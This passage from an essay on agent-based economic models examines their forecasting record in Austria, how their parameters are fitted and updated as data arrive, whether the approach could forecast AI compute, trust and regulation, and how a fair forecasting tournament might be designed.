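For Austria from 2011 to 2019, the model's average error was 1.22 percentage points. It was 0.42 in the five years that Jaraiz labels normal and about 2.2 in the other four, during and after the eurozone debt crisis. Guessing 2% every year would have given an average error of 0.54 in the normal years, so the model was only slightly better even then. Jaraiz also chose the labels afterwards. A forecaster in 2011 did not know that 2012 would be a crisis year, so 1.22 is a better guide to the error a user could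 have expected.

Human forecasters had trouble with the crisis too. Seven institutions predicted that Austria's economy would grow by about 1% in 2013, but it shrank by 0.3%.

Jaraiz argues that because two such different simulations both forecast Austria well, the input-output table must matter more than the behavioural rules. His results for other countries weaken this argument. The same program with a German table predicted too much growth in all nine years, by 3.7 percentage points on average. With a French table, it predicted that the French economy would shrink by 9.9% in 2018, but the economy grew by 1.75%.

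The Covid-19 pandemic is the best test of how such models forecast during a regime change, because Poledna and colleagues published a projection in April 2020, before they knew the outcome. They predicted that Austrian GDP would fall by slightly more than 6% in 2020, and it fell by 6.6%.

That result is impressive, but it covers a single event and relied on outside inputs. Poledna and colleagues took the path of foreign trade from another forecaster's scenario and estimated the effect of the lockdown from unemployment data. They also assumed that the lockdown would end in mid-May and not return, but Austria imposed new restrictions in the autumn. Some errors probably offset one another. For 2021 they predicted growth of more than 2.5%, close to the forecasts of Austrian institutes, but Jaraiz puts actual growth at 4.6%.

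Hindsight does not ensure a good fit either. Jaraiz later simulated the same pandemic, entering the restrictions month by month. His model produced a fall of 4.6% in the first year and a rebound of 13.5% in the second. Although the sequence of lockdowns was correct, the simulated speed of firms' recovery was wrong.

Other researchers have used the Austrian model to study financial crises and the inflation of 2021–2023, according to Meligrana and colleagues. Jaraiz also cites a crisis-forecasting extension by two of the model's developers, Cars Hommes and Sebastian Poledna. Crises are the right test of whether such models forecast better than trend lines. But when researchers build a crisis model after the crisis, they already know which mechanisms to include, even if they don't fit the model to the later data.

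The 39 Austrian forecasts also benefited from hindsight. They used revised statistics and input-output tables that appear four to five years late in Austria, so nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a test with the originally published data to future work.

### Fitting actors to totals

Critics often say that agent-based models have enough parameters to match almost any history. Poledna and colleagues responded by taking as many parameters as possible directly from data, such as tax rates and the number of firms in each industry. Forecasting tests are another safeguard, because a model that only fits past data should do badly on new data, but neither safeguard ensures that the parameters are correct.

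Different parameters can produce the same total. In the three-laboratory model, for example, trust recovers a fifth of its distance from 0.6 each quarter, and it settles at 0.5 if incidents reduce it by a constant 0.02 a quarter. It also settles at 0.5 if it recovers only a tenth of that distance and incidents reduce it by 0.01. A forecaster could not distinguish the two cases from a long series of polls at 0.5. But if a scandal cut trust to 0.4, it would recover to 0.42 after one quarter in the first case and 0.41 in the second. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and solving it requires data on how the system responds to changes.

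Even with suitable data, most agent-based models have no formula for the probability that a given set of parameters would produce the observed history. Simulation-based inference avoids the need for one:

1. The modeller chooses a plausible range for each parameter.
2. The program draws many sets of parameters from these ranges and runs the model with each.
3. A neural network learns to infer the parameters from the results of a run.
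4. The modeller gives the network the real data, and it returns a probability distribution for the parameters.

Wiese and colleagues used this method to fit four parameters, running it with a million samples for each of the eight combinations of switches. One parameter determines how far a shortage of capital limits a firm's production plans, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Before fitting, every value was equally likely, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Fitting to 23 years of Austrian data reduced the standard deviation by only about 40%, to about 0.17, partly because the procedure matched only the average growth rates of five series.

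The estimates also depend on the method. Across the 38 countries, the corresponding parameter for labour shortages averaged 0.54 with one kind of neural network and 0.45 with another. Reporting results for a single best-fitting set of parameters hides this uncertainty. It would be better to draw many sets from the fitted distribution and run the model with each.

Faster fitting methods look for the direction in which a small parameter change improves the match. Meligrana and colleagues explain that this is difficult because firms hire whole workers and meet buyers at random, so a tiny parameter change can alter who gets a job and make total output jump. In their tests, ordinary estimates of the direction could work one quarter ahead but became unreliable over four quarters. Automatic differentiation, which computes the direction from the program's own calculations, kept working, but it ignores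 the jumps and so can be biased.

Sensitivity tests show which conclusions depend on an uncertain parameter. The table changes only how fast trust recovers in Run A.

| Share of the distance recovered each quarter | First restriction starts | It lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | quarter 2 | for ever |
| 0.20 | quarter 2 | 10 quarters |
| 0.25 | quarter 2 | 6 quarters |

A forecaster unsure of this fraction could still predict when the restriction starts, but should not give a single figure for how long it lasts. Changing one parameter at a time can miss combinations that matter, so if the regulator's thresholds are also uncertain, the modeller should vary them together with the recovery rate.

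### Updating the actors as data arrive

Fitting estimates the model's parameters, but forecasters also need to know the actors' current states. Weather forecasters face a similar problem because they have no instruments in most of the atmosphere. They regularly correct their simulations with new measurements, a process called data assimilation. Two of the main data assimilation methods could also work for coupled models.

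A particle filter runs many versions of the simulated world and gives more weight to those that match new data. It can therefore use polls about trust to estimate how compute is divided among the laboratories. Suppose a forecaster knows that the three laboratories have 100 units of compute in total, and considers the divisions in Run A and Run B equally likely. In quarter 1, trust would be 0.485 in Run A and 0.520 in Run B. If a poll with a standard error of 0.02 measures trust at 0.49, the probability of Run A rises to 75%. In quarter 2, trust would be 0.370 in Run A and 0.440 in Run B. If the next poll measures it at 0.38, the probability of Run A rises above 99%.

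A real filter would start with thousands of possible divisions. After each poll, it would drop most of the unlikely ones and copy the likely ones. Its main weakness is that it can only select from the simulated worlds it contains. If the polls fell because of a scandal in another industry, the filter would still attribute the fall to the three laboratories. With many hidden variables, nearly all the weight can also end up on a few of these worlds.

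An ensemble Kalman filter moves every simulated world towards the data instead of selecting among the worlds. Suppose simulated trust and the poll are equally uncertain, so the filter moves trust halfway to the poll. Suppose also that when trust is 0.01 lower, the riskiest laboratory usually has half a unit more compute. If the poll is 0.04 below a simulated world's trust, the filter lowers that world's trust by 0.02 and gives its riskiest laboratory one more unit of compute.

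A Kalman filter needs fewer simulated worlds than a particle filter, but it works best for quantities that change smoothly. For example, averaging a world that has a licensing law with one that doesn't won't produce a possible legal system. The filter's corrections can also add chips that no company made or bought, so the program has to make the accounts balance again afterwards. A forecaster with a coupled model of AI might use a Kalman filter for compute and trust, and a particle filter for laws and pauses.

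### Does the record in economics transfer to AI?

A sceptic can argue that agent-based models of economies rely on many actors, long data series, complete accounts and recurring events, all of which AI forecasters lack. If so, a good record in Austria is no reason to trust a model of AI laboratories.

Austria has more than half a million businesses, so most individual surprises cancel out. In AI, a few laboratories use a large part of the world's compute, so one board's decision can change the total, and more data will not remove this difference. But important actors in AI often publish their plans, and a model can use these as inputs, as with Anthropic's announced delay to its next training run. Nobody has this information for every Austrian business. Announcements help for only a few quarters, however, and companies may exaggerate their plans to impress investors. OpenAI's two pauses in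 2026 followed incidents that no published plan would have revealed.

The data on AI also cover only a short period. Poledna and colleagues had 53 quarters of data on the main aggregates before their first forecast. A quarterly series of AI chip sales that began in 2023 will not reach that length until 2036. Wiese and colleagues could add evidence from 38 countries, but AI chips have only one world market. Data on public trust are less scarce, because polls cover many countries, and those countries have had different scandals and laws.

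AI also has no equivalent of the national accounts. Austria's statistics record what each industry buys and what each sector owes. For AI, even total chip sales are uncertain, and pollsters do not ask the same questions about trust. This problem is the easiest of the four to fix. Governments could require companies to report their chips and electricity use, and pollsters could repeat the same questions every quarter.

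The lack of recurring regimes is the hardest problem to overcome. Austria has had many recessions, but no country has decades of experience with AI licensing. The Lucas critique implies that data from before the first licensing law may not show how laboratories will behave under it.

One reply is that conditional forecasts need less knowledge, because the forecaster does not have to predict whether a law will pass. The Austrian study partly supports this. When Poledna and colleagues gave their model the actual path of trade and government spending, its three-year GDP error fell from 2.96 to about 1.26. But a simple autoregressive model with the same information did almost as well, with an error of 1.44, so most of the gain came from the information rather than from the simulated firms. A forecaster who assumes the law passes must also still predict how laboratories will respond, which is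 the hardest question.

Modelling actors in detail can expose a missing assumption even when it does not improve the forecast. Jaraiz suspected that his German forecasts were too high because the model took foreign demand as given. He tested this by simulating Germany together with France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The average error hardly changed, from 3.68 to 3.66 points. The countries did not yet exchange goods dynamically during the forecast, so foreign demand may still be the cause. An equation for German GDP alone would not have allowed the test. Similarly, anyone building a model of laboratories must state who pays for new chips and who may refuse a permit.

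The sceptic is right that we can infer little about the likely errors of an agent-based model of AI from the Austrian error rates. But trend extrapolation and human forecasts also rely on short data series, with no past cases of AI licensing to draw on. All AI forecasts therefore need wide margins of error, and the sceptic's argument does not settle which method is best.

### A fair test

To settle that question, each team would have to deposit its predictions, code and random seeds with a third party before the forecast period begins. Otherwise a team could adjust its model after seeing the results, or publish only its successes. The rules would also have to specify the data source for each forecast question and whether later revisions to the data count.

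The coupled model should compete with simpler versions of itself as well as with people:

| Competitor | What it uses | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line | Past values of each total | Whether any complexity helps |
| Macro-only model | Equations linking compute, trust and law | Whether simulating actors helps |
| Actor-only model | The same actors, responding to a fixed path for the totals | Whether feedback helps |
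| Human forecasters | Their own judgement and public information | Whether the model adds to informed judgement |

All the competitors need the same cut-off date for information. If human forecasters can read the news until Friday but the model's data end in June, the test measures how recent their information is as well as their skill. The test could also include a combination of the human and model forecasts, since the model may be useful to people even if its own forecasts are less accurate than theirs.

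The questions should cover compute, trust and law, because a coupled model is meant to link them. For example, how many H100-equivalents will the five largest laboratories use at the end of next year? What share of Americans will say in a specified poll that AI is harming society? Will a national licensing law be in force by a given date? The test should also include questions about individual laboratories, since a macro-only model cannot answer these without extra assumptions.

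Yes-or-no questions can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If a law passes, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and one of 30% scores 0.49. For a quantity, each team could give a 90% interval, scored as its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are again better, so this rule favors narrow intervals but penalizes those that miss the outcome. If compute turns out to be 38 million H100-equivalents, an interval of 28 to 36 million scores 8 + 20 × 2 = 48, while one of 24 to 42 million scores 18.

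The organisers should define regime changes before the test begins, unlike Jaraiz, who labelled his normal years afterwards. They could count any new binding national law on AI as a regime change, along with any pause in training of at least ten days at one of the five largest laboratories. They would then publish separate scores for quarters with and without such events. The Austrian evidence suggests that a trend line will be hard to beat in quarters without them.

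Conditional forecasts need a rule for when the condition is not met. The usual solution is to cancel those questions, but then a forecast conditional on a licensing law gets no score unless the law passes. Teams should therefore submit forecasts for several possible policies, so that at least one set can be scored.

The third party should keep forecasts sealed until the questions close, because published forecasts can change the outcome. Teams could still publish other work for policymakers, but the organisers would have to treat any public forecast as a possible influence on events.

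A convincing result would take several years. If two forecasters are equally good, each has about a 5% chance of winning at least eight out of ten independent questions. But questions about AI are rarely independent, because a single chip shortage could decide half of them. Ten questions in one year might amount to only two or three independent tests. The organisers should spread the questions over several years, countries and kinds of event, and start while the first major AI laws are still ahead.
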